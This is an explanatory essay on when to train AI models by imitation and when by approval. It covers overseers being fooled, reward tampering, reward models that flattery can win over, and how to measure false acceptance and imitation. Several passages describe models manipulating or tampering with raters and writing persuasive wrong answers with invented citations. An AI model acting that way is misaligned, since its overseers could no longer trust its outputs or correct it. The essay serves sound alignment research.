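# Choosing between imitation and approval feedback for unevenly capable AI systems

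## The problem of a model that can fool its overseer but cannot copy them

Developers use people to teach an AI model how to behave in two basic ways. In imitation training, a person does the task and the developer trains the model to produce what that person would produce in the same situation. In approval training, the model does the task, a person rates the result, and the developer trains the model to produce results that earn higher ratings. The person in either role is the overseer, who may have AI tools to help. Large language models usually go through both kinds of training. The balance between them matters most when the model is better than the overseer at some things and worse at others.

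Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described the problem in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, one of a series of posts about controlling AI on the website Arbital. He thought approval was better suited to weak reasoners, since they probably can't fool the person rating them, and imitation to very powerful reasoners, since they can reproduce what a person does. But practical systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and subhuman in others, and such a system may "be able to manipulate the user while being unable to imitate them". The ratings are then unreliable because the model can manipulate the rater, and the demonstrations are of little use because the model can't follow them. Christiano's proposed remedy is for the overseer to do the task in a way that the model can copy.

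### One medical question under both kinds of training

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache, and the chatbot's overseer is a doctor. A good answer warns that taking both raises the risk of bleeding.

For imitation training the developer needs demonstrations, which here means a large set of patients' questions, each with an answer that the doctor wrote. Training then makes those answers as probable as possible under the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, state this objective formally. For N pairs of question and answer, it comes to choosing the model's parameters θ so that this sum is as large as possible:

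$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is the doctor's answer to it, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that answer.

A perfect learner under this objective gives each answer as often as the doctor does. If the doctor gives the warning 95 times in 100 and forgets it 5 times, the learner does the same. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls this kind of system a "copycat" and says its appeal is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. You can be confident that it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. It is slightly unclear what the user "would do" in the AI's position, so Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control. For the chatbot, this means the doctor types into the same window.

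Approval training needs the patients' questions but no answers from the doctor. The model writes the answers, and the doctor scores each one or picks the better of two. A perfect learner gives whichever answer has the highest expected rating. That answer can be better than anything the doctor would have written between appointments, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. It can also be much worse. If a confident paragraph with an invented citation gets a higher rating than the plain warning, the perfect approval learner writes that paragraph every time, whereas the perfect imitator would go wrong in 5 cases out of 100.

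The rating scale matters too, even when the rater is honest and well informed. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The AI puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across is the action most likely to score 1, so the AI drives. The same scale would lead a medical chatbot to declare a drug safe whenever it was probably safe. Christiano's fix is to make the ratings reflect the stakes, so that wrongly calling something safe scores very badly and excess caution loses only a little.

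In another Arbital post, Christiano groups imitation and approval as "act-based" approaches and says their common drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user. This limit also provides some of their safety, because the AI doesn't take actions whose point the user can't see. The user can be somewhat less smart than the AI but has to come close, perhaps by spending days on a decision that the AI makes in seconds. If the AI is far ahead of the overseer, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* to let the overseer consult another approval-directed AI while judging. Researchers call this amplification when the AI helpers are copies of the model in training.

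### Predicting approval and learning from ratings

Christiano first proposed approval as a rule for choosing an agent's actions. Developers now use reinforcement learning to raise a model's ratings, which leaves a different amount of room for manipulation.

An approval-directed agent estimates how the overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The rating is mostly hypothetical. In one version in the Arbital post, a predictor estimates how the overseer would rate an action from 0 to 1 if they understood the situation and had a few hours to judge it. A doctor with a few hours could look up the citation and find that it doesn't exist.

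In reinforcement learning the model acts, a real rating comes back, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Whatever raised the rating gets reinforced, and that includes changes to the rater. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that a developer trains on its user's satisfaction. It may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their formal version writes δ(s,a) for the overseer's true approval of action a in situation s, and c for an amount by which the resulting situation s′ shifts the recorded feedback. (Think of a button that adds points to the score.) Even if it looks only one step ahead, standard reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

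$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s,a]$$

whereas the designer wanted the action that maximises δ(s,a) alone. If the button is worth more points than good work, the best policy is to press the button.

Uesato and colleagues remove the extra term with a method they trace to Christiano's proposal. At each step the model draws two actions independently. It carries out one, asks for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback. Pressing the button still inflates the score, but the inflated score goes to whatever action the model happened to ask about, so on average training doesn't favour pressing the button. In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, but agents with decoupled feedback did not and still did the task well.

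This doesn't settle the chatbot case, because the proof assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate and that tampering shifts the feedback on every action equally. A misleading medical answer breaks the first assumption. The doctor has to read the answer to rate it, so its persuasiveness affects δ itself, and asking about one action while taking another doesn't prevent that. Christiano conceded that an overseer may wrongly give a high rating to an action they don't understand, and that an approval-directed agent might find and take that action. Christiano hoped that an agent could also choose its internal reasoning steps by approval, so that it wouldn't look for such errors. Christiano thought that whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way was probably the most important open question about the idea.

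*MONA* (2025) describes a more recent relative of the approval-directed agent. The overseer rates each step by how much it seems to improve future prospects, and training optimises one step at a time, without credit for what happens later. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for learning a long scheme whose purpose the overseer can't see, since the scheme's steps earn no extra approval. According to the paper, this removes cheating spread over many steps but leaves cheating within a single step, which should be easier to deal with. A model could still give a patient a persuasive wrong answer, since that takes only one step.

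### Four combinations of ability

Christiano's observation concerns two abilities, which a developer can consider separately. The table gives the kind of training that each combination suggests.

| | Cannot persuade the overseer of something false | Can persuade the overseer of something false |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot imitate the overseer** | Approval training | **Hard case: neither is reliable as it stands** |
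| **Can imitate the overseer** | Either works; approval may surpass the demonstrator | Imitation training |

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* doesn't discuss systems that can imitate but cannot persuade, though such systems are familiar. Transcription software is one example, and nobody worries that it will persuade its overseer of anything. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning was already imitation under other names, with transcription software copying human transcribers and image classifiers copying human labellers.

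The table is a simplification, because the abilities to fool and to imitate an overseer both come in degrees and depend on the task and the person. A model that could convince a layperson that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin might fail to convince a haematologist. A haematologist is also harder to imitate, so switching to a more expert overseer can remove a model's ability to imitate its overseer as well as its ability to fool them.

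One reason to expect the hard case is that a model can persuade its overseer by finding a single output that gets past them, but to imitate the overseer it has to match them across everything the task involves. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that most realistic systems will be unable to copy human performance exactly in any rich domain, however superhuman they are elsewhere.

A small result from Damani and colleagues points the same way. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written bug fixes from a dataset with 22,000 training examples. The model learned to make small, local edits like a human programmer's, but struggled to improve at fixing the bugs. Their explanation is that the size of an edit is visible in a demonstration, whereas its correctness is only implicit. If that holds more widely, a model can learn the look of expert work well before the substance, and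 the look is a good part of what persuades people. This is at most a hint, since the experiment tested one modest model on one coding task and didn't measure persuasion.

A developer in the hard case will also be drawn to approval, even though the model can persuade the rater. When a robot can stack blocks only more slowly than its human demonstrator, exact imitation gives the wrong answer. Christiano writes that the obvious response is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. He thought this a sensible approach and "the only one which we really understand at the moment". But such a score is a form of approval, so it is open to the same persuasion.

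There is some reason to favour imitation over approval feedback here. Christiano expected in 2016 that imitation, as developers scaled it up, would stop working before it became dangerous. In a comment on the Arbital post about act-based agents, Ryan Carey made the related point that actions drawn from something like the human range will often be close to acceptable ones. A system that optimises can instead choose extreme actions that score well for reasons nobody foresaw, and some of those could be catastrophic. Approval training applies much more optimisation pressure (how hard training or selection pushes towards higher scores) than imitation does.

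### How current models mix the two

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, a modern language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Both stages are imitation, but in the first the model imitates whoever wrote the text, and few of those people would be considered overseers.

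With approval feedback, the developer shows people pairs of the model's own answers and records which they prefer. People are too slow to score all the answers that training produces, so the developer commonly uses their choices to train a second network, called the reward model, which scores outputs in their place. The system then has a second judge it can fool. According to the guide, the method's known weakness is that this judge is itself a model, which an answer can trick or win over with flattery or padding. The reward model might accept an answer that the doctor would never have accepted.

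The base policy is the model's distribution over outputs at the moment approval training begins. The name is a little confusing, because by then the model has usually gone through fine-tuning and is no longer a base model. Developers often penalise drift away from the base policy, and they measure the drift with KL divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is

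$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and the order matters. Take the doctor who gives the warning 95% of the time and a model that always gives it. With the model as P and the doctor as Q, the divergence is about 0.05, which is tiny. With the doctor as P it is infinite, because the doctor sometimes does a thing to which the model gives no probability at all. Imitation training minimises the version with the demonstrator first. So in principle it punishes a model without limit for never making the doctor's mistake.

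The drift penalty in reinforcement learning is a KL divergence with the model's policy as its first argument. Damani and colleagues subtract β·KL(π‖π₀) from the reward, where π is the model's policy and π₀ is the policy they want it to stay near. A larger β holds the model closer to π₀. They note that if π₀ was learned from human demonstrations, the penalty is a mild form of imitation. In their setting, it did less to keep outputs human-like than rewarding human-likeness directly.

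The leading developers' documents show the same mixture, and in much of the training they describe, the demonstrator or rater isn't a person. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". OpenAI says the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the pretraining data includes text that other models generated, crowd workers supply preferences, and language models or fixed rules do the grading in reinforcement learning.

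The same document reports that Anthropic searched the training transcripts for cases where the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, this happened in most of the long agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through a programming task over many steps. By the end, it happened in around 5% of the exercises meant to train good conduct. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involve gaming the grader. Still, when a model in ordinary reinforcement learning works out what its grader will reward, it is doing part of what Christiano's approval-directed agent does by design, though it is predicting a real grader's quick score rather than the overseer's considered one.

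When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, developers can train on that check without a demonstrator or a rater. The choice between imitation and approval matters most for tasks that have no such check, and training on checkable tasks doesn't seem to help much with those. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a small Llama model started at 26.0 on Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges open-ended answers. Training with automatic checks left it at 25.0 to 27.2, while training with a reward model and chat prompts raised it to 45.9.

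## Measuring persuasion and imitation before choosing

To place a model in the table of four combinations, a developer needs two measurements for the particular model, overseer and task. One is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as right. The other is how closely the model can match the demonstrator's work after training on it.

General benchmarks measure neither persuasion nor imitation. A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, whereas false acceptance depends on whether the overseer accepts the model's wrong answers. Suppose one medical chatbot gets 95% of questions right but the doctor misses all its errors, while another gets 80% right and the doctor catches nearly every error. The first has the better score, but the doctor's ratings are a much better training signal for the second. Benchmarks also compare answers with a key rather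 than with what a demonstrator would say, so a model that imitates the doctor perfectly loses marks whenever it copies one of the doctor's mistakes.

One score can mislead even as a measure of correctness, because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Patients will word their questions in many ways, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that models with nearly tied scores on a single wording can differ in reliability across several.

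### Testing the overseer with planted errors

To measure false acceptance, the developer needs outputs that somebody has already checked. For the medical chatbot, this might be 200 answers to patients' questions, of which pharmacists have confirmed that 100 contain an error. The doctor rates them with the same tools and the same time per answer as in training, without knowing how many are wrong. If the doctor accepts 12 of the wrong ones, then

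$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} = \frac{12}{100} = 12\%$$

If the developer collects comparisons instead of verdicts, the equivalent measure is the share of pairs in which the doctor prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

The set has to include right answers, because an overseer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three AI models judged whether citations referred to real papers. Their majority vote was correct for 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations, but for only 32.7% of 52 citations to real papers. The 52 were hard cases that the dataset had also mislabeled until an audit corrected them. Someone had to look the papers up to find the mistake, because the raters shared it and adding more of the same kind wouldn't have exposed it.

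*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which researchers try to induce a false claim in an AI-written answer, then check whether an AI judge flags it. Some of the judge's apparent false alarms were correct, because the answer had avoided the induced claim but contained a different error. The automatic label was wrong in those cases, so a person should review disagreements between the judge and the labels before anyone calculates the judge's error rate.

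It's also better to plant the model's own mistakes than errors a human tester invents, which are a poor guide to the ones approval training will produce. A tester might change a dose, whereas the model might learn to write a confident paragraph with an invented citation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round evaluation of several language models, concludes that fluent writing and the way a model cites sources strongly shape human judgements and can hide factual errors. In a tougher version of the test, testers instruct the model to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. The rise in the doctor's false acceptance rate is a rough measure of the added effect of persuasion.

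The developer can also check whether the model's explanations help doctors judge its answers or only make the answers more convincing. One group of doctors sees only the model's answer, and another sees the same answer with its reasoning. If the reasoning raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it isn't helping doctors tell them apart. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes a small human study with a similar split, in which 19 undergraduates rated responses to 40 competition-level maths problems under two conditions. No student saw the same problem in both conditions, so none could recall an earlier verdict on it.

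Some of the test's errors should match opinions the overseer already holds. Sycophancy, where a model agrees with someone it should correct, misleads an overseer for a different reason than a persuasive argument does, and a test with only neutral errors would miss it.

It takes a lot of planted errors to establish that a rate is low. If the doctor accepts none of 50 wrong answers, the true rate could still be about 6%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. And 6% may be plenty for a model that tries many answers. If each differently worded wrong answer had an independent 5% chance of getting past the doctor, the chance that at least one of 50 would get past is

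$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a doctor who knows the warfarin interaction well might reject all 50. But the average rate is weak evidence about the most misleading answer the model could find, and approval training pushes the model toward that kind of answer.

### What persuasion experiments suggest

False acceptance depends on the setting, so published research can only suggest what to expect. Researchers have much more evidence about a related ability, changing people's opinions.

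*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

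The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

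The AI's lead seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The coached debaters tied with the AI when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed. This limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

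Whether the claims were true mattered much less, as accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This is the closest the study comes to measuring false acceptance, and it's not encouraging. It also suggests running the planted-error test on answers as long as those the model will write in practice, since a doctor who catches the error in a 50-word answer might miss it among 37 claims.

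A result for one model may not hold for another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but by different amounts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

A field experiment found a far smaller effect in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 people spend a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically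 indistinguishable from zero, though a broader index of attitudes moved slightly. Others used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to the platform. But rarity can't fully explain why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did get the message, it was only about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. They suggest that a brief remark in a chat about something else is a weak treatment. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

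These limits are less reassuring about overseers than about voters. An overseer reads every output they rate and focuses on it. In both respects, rating is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of passing remarks.

### Changing an opinion and misleading a rater

Still, we can't infer a false acceptance rate from either experiment. An overseer who accepts a wrong answer has made an error, but a policy position has no answer key, and someone who moves 10 points towards it may have learned something true. The scales also differ, since an overseer either accepts or rejects an answer. A shift of 5 points out of 100 could push many ratings past the threshold for acceptance, or none, depending on how close they were to it.

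Overseers have some advantages over the people in these studies. Checking is their job, they can look things up, and they may be experts. Knowledge helped a little in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A doctor's knowledge of warfarin presumably helps more than a voter's familiarity with a policy debate, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

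Timing, on the other hand, puts the overseer at a disadvantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An opinion that fades may never affect a vote, but the model learns from a doctor's rating even if the doctor has second thoughts that evening.

The persuasion research makes it plausible that a current model can get wrong work past a non-expert who has little time and no way to check it. The research doesn't settle whether a model can do the same with an expert who can check, so the developer has to run the planted-error test.

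### Testing imitation

To test imitation in a medical chatbot, for example, a developer can show judges unlabeled answers from the chatbot and a doctor to the same question and ask them to pick the doctor's. If judges are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. But the chatbot might write exactly like the doctor and give different advice, so the developer also needs to compare outcomes, such as how often each sends patients to hospital and whether they send the same patients.

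The most useful evidence comes from research on simulated users, models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can train and test chatbots without recruiting people. Playing a customer takes less expertise than being a doctor, but it is a good test of imitation because the aim is to do what a real person would do, and researchers can compare the model's behavior with recordings of real people.

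*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers using customer-service conversations from a mobile app. Annotators saw a real conversation beside a simulated one and had to say which was real. When the simulation came from a general-purpose model that had only been instructed to play the customer, they answered correctly almost every time. The researchers also trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. They fine-tuned it on real customers' replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the course of the real conversation and ending in the same place. The second stage still counts as imitation training because it rewards the model for matching what the real customer did.

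| Simulated customer | Annotators identified it | Gave contact details (real customers: 51.2%) | Same outcome as the real customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | over 98% | 5.8% to 79.7% | 50% to 59% |
| 7B model, fine-tuning only | 61.8% | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| 7B model, both stages | 49.5% | 50.5% | 79.2% |

The model that was only fine-tuned sounded fairly human but rarely made the decision that half of real customers made. Annotators would struggle to notice this because any single refusal is believable. They mostly recognized the general models by their style, such as a lack of typos and half-finished sentences or a tendency to give too much information at once.

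*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. Annotators took 83.7% of the model-written student programs for human work and rated them more plausible than programs by real students. Yet faulty conditions and boundary mistakes made up about two thirds of the models' errors, whereas 28.3% of the real programs had errors that fell into a leftover category. Real students' mistakes are messier than people expect, so a blind test on its own measures how well the model fits the judges' idea of the demonstrator.

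*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to simulate users and compared it with leading general-purpose models. On RealUserSim, a benchmark that scores agreement with real users' behaviour across whole conversations, it scored 94.0 against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best general model tested. Most of the gain came from better simulating how users pace a conversation and release information. GPT-5.5 was already close to perfect at keeping to a persona. On a broader index of simulation skills, the trained model was barely ahead, at 65.7 against 64.9, so its advantage depends a lot on what the benchmark covers.

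The same AI agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users and 82% to 84% when frontier models played the users, presumably because the models explained themselves clearly and cooperated. Models trained specifically to simulate users came much closer to the real figure, though one was still 10 points off.

### Decisions and long stretches of activity

An imitation can match an average while making errors that cancel out. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen cut each real conversation off at a chosen point and asked a model to write the customer's next message. Another model then labelled that message and the real one on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. Since both messages followed the same history, any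 difference came from the imitation rather than from earlier drift in the conversation.

The simulated messages were on average only 0.09 steps too keen for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps too keen for those who never did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and simulated ones in only 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error fivefold, but it made the messages less keen for buyers and non-buyers alike, so the gap in error between the two groups hardly changed.

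The same method would work for the doctor. An evaluator could give the model a real consultation up to some point, ask it for the next reply, and compare that reply with the doctor's. The comparison should be made separately for patients who turned out to be seriously ill and those who didn't, because a model that is slightly too relaxed about the seriously ill patients and slightly too cautious about the others could still match the doctor's overall referral rate exactly.

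A model's knowledge can make it worse at imitating people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT-6 model pushed back in 27.1% of cases after either, and its replies depended mostly on whether the assistant was correct. In one conversation, the assistant had agreed with a user who argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, playing that user, corrected the physics.

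Here a strength interferes with imitation, much as in Christiano's hard case, but this doesn't happen with every simulator. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, though they pushed back too often overall. Instructing the first simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown helped somewhat, but it still disputed challenges it judged to be wrong.

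Imitation over hours or days is harder to assess, and there is less evidence about it. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, recorded 43 hours of activity in a shared office and simulated the five people they had observed most. The best methods, which gave the model statistics about real routines, matched the overall mix of activities but split the day into too many pieces and made each person's days too alike. A simulation could also match the group while getting individuals wrong, so a model that resembles doctors in general may not resemble the doctor meant to oversee it. But five office workers are a very small sample, and the task was to predict their routines, not to do their jobs.

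### Inability, or training for another purpose

A general-purpose assistant that plays a customer poorly may still be capable of playing one well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. For example, a child may understand that other people can hold false beliefs but fail a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her.

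Much of the shortfall in user simulation seems to be in performance rather than capacity. In TRACER, the starting model matched the real outcome in 53.7% of conversations, and training on roughly 8,000 conversations raised this to 79.2% without enlarging the model. It's also hard to believe that Claude Opus 5 lacks some capacity that a 9-billion-parameter model has. Phan and colleagues blame assistant training, which rewards models for being helpful and explicit when real users are often neither. Chen gives a similar explanation for the customers who never walk away.

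But helpfulness can't explain everything. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in TRACER, it was far too reluctant, giving its contact details in only 5.8% of conversations. Phan and colleagues built their simulator on small Qwen models, which made the agent's tasks about 15 points harder than real users did. Even the best TRACER models got roughly a fifth of outcomes wrong. Some of those errors must occur because people are unpredictable, since the same customer might decide differently on another day.

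In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models often reproduced the direction of a human effect but made different errors from humans, and larger models weren't consistently closer to human behaviour.

The developer should fine-tune the model on the demonstrator's work before measuring anything, since a test before fine-tuning mostly reflects the model's earlier training. They can then double the number of demonstrations and measure again. If the gap between the model's answers and the demonstrator's keeps shrinking, more data may close it. If the gap stops shrinking while the model still matches the demonstrator much less closely than the demonstrator matches their own earlier answers to the same questions, the model probably can't imitate them, at least from demonstrations of that kind.

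### Uneven ability within one job

The persuasion and imitation studies use different tasks, so they can't show directly that one model is strong at persuasion and weak at imitation. Evidence on how a single model's ability varies across tasks partly makes up for this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a trained model. On their own, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A single employee might do all of this work in a week. If an engineer can write the inference code and the agent usually can't, the agent won't imitate the engineer on that task, however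 well it checks training runs.

A high success rate shows only that imitation might be possible, because an agent that succeeds at 79% of checks may do them in a way no engineer would.

Broader tests find a similar unevenness. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with groups of people. The models' scores ranged over 45.27 points on average across cognitive functions, compared with 9.44 for the human groups. The best model beat humans on most functions, but models were markedly weaker on tests of metacognition and self-awareness than on social or situational ones. This unevenness can mislead overseers who judge models the way they judge people. A person who explains a drug interaction fluently has usually understood it, but fluency is weaker evidence of understanding when the writer is a model.

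*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) comes closest to showing the pattern that makes the hard case likely. It estimates eight capabilities for several AI systems and finds that their profiles have roughly the same shape. Language, knowledge of facts and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities, while planning actions and working out means to an end were among the weakest. Persuasion draws mainly on the strong capabilities, but copying an expert through a long piece of work also needs the weak ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the profiles come from a set of tests that don't measure how a particular overseer would fare.

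### Where current models fall into the hard case

The hard case mostly doesn't apply to short written exchanges with thousands of recorded examples. A small model can learn to pass for a customer and to make about the right number of the customer's decisions. Such a model may well be able to fool an overseer, but the developer can use imitation instead if they have tested it on the decisions that matter. The same is probably true of the warfarin question, because the answer is short, doctors can write many examples, and the doctor can check the advice in a drug reference.

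A general-purpose model that has only been told to act like the demonstrator will often appear to be in the hard case. This is partly a result of its earlier training, and a few thousand demonstrations may be enough to move it out of that case.

An AI is most likely to persuade better than it imitates on long expert tasks that produce polished work that is slow to check, such as a multi-day research report. The expert's record shows the finished document but few of the choices behind it, and current agents still fail many tasks that last only a few hours. The overseer receives many pages with far more claims than they have time to look up, and AI persuasion worked best under those conditions. Writing complex inference code is also a long expert task, but the result is not clearly slow to check, because an engineer can run it and see whether it works.

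Even for research reports, this is an inference from separate experiments, because none of the studies here measured false acceptance and imitation for the same model, overseer and task. A developer could measure both fairly easily by taking fifty past reports with known mistakes, seeing how many the usual reviewer catches, and then fine-tuning the model on the remaining reports to see how closely it can imitate them.

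## How imitation training fails when the learner falls short

A perfect imitator of a doctor makes the same mistakes as the doctor, equally often, and adds none of its own. A model that can't copy the doctor has to do something else, and it's surprisingly hard to say which of the things it can do is the closest imitation. Christiano's example in Arbital's *Against mimicry* is a robot learning to stack blocks.

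### The block-stacking robot

In one example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks by imitation. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't stack that quickly. It can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, or it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. We would want it to stack slowly, although the person never does that. But Christiano points out that under many natural definitions, the "best" imitation is to fail every time.

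To check this, treat each trial as ending in a fast stack, a slow stack or a failure. One common measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

A robot that always fails is at a distance of ½(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95 from the person. A robot that always stacks slowly is at ½(0.95 + 0.05 + 1) = 1.00, the largest possible distance, because it never does anything the person does.

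A discriminator is a model that classifies outputs as the learner's or the demonstrator's. Given a single trial that is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the best possible discriminator is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which is 100% for the slow robot. For the failing robot it is 97.5%, because the discriminator mistakes the person's occasional failures for the robot's.

With the robot's distribution first, KL divergence gives a robot that always fails a score of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A robot that stacks slowly scores infinity, because the person never stacks slowly. With the person's distribution first, every robot scores infinity, because none of them can stack fast.

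To compare robots with the person first, we can pretend that each robot takes each of the person's actions at least 0.1% of the time. A language model has something like this floor. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that it gives some probability even to many sequences it would practically never produce.

| Robot's behaviour | Total variation distance | KL, robot first | KL, person first, with the 0.1% floor | Perfect discriminator is right |
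|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.0 | 6.36 | 97.5% |
| Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | 0.95 | infinite | 6.51 | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 1.00 | infinite | 6.71 | 100% |

The robot in the middle row fails as often as the person and otherwise stacks slowly, which is close to what we want. It ties for best with the robot that always fails on total variation distance and against the discriminator, but the robot that always fails alone scores best on both KL divergences. The robot that always fails also does best on a simpler test, in which we watch one trial by the person and one by the robot and check whether they match. It matches the person 5% of the time, the robot in the middle row 0.25% of the time, and the slow robot never.

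Under all of these measures, a slow stack is no closer to a fast stack than a collapsed pile is, so the robot gets no credit for nearly doing the right thing.

### What replaces the guarantee

The slow robot is useful even though it breaks the copycat's guarantee of never doing anything its user wouldn't do, while the robot that always fails keeps the guarantee but is useless. Christiano concludes that we don't have this guarantee when the learner can't match the person, and that we wouldn't want it. The learner's behavior then depends on how its objective scores near misses.

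Suppose the developer scores the robot on where the blocks end up. Slow stacking then matches the person's successes perfectly. If the score instead compares the position of the arm at every tenth of a second, the slow robot soon falls behind, and a robot that waves an empty gripper around at full speed might do better. The demonstrations don't settle which comparison is right, so the developer has to decide. (The person could also demonstrate slow stacking, which is the remedy Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*.)

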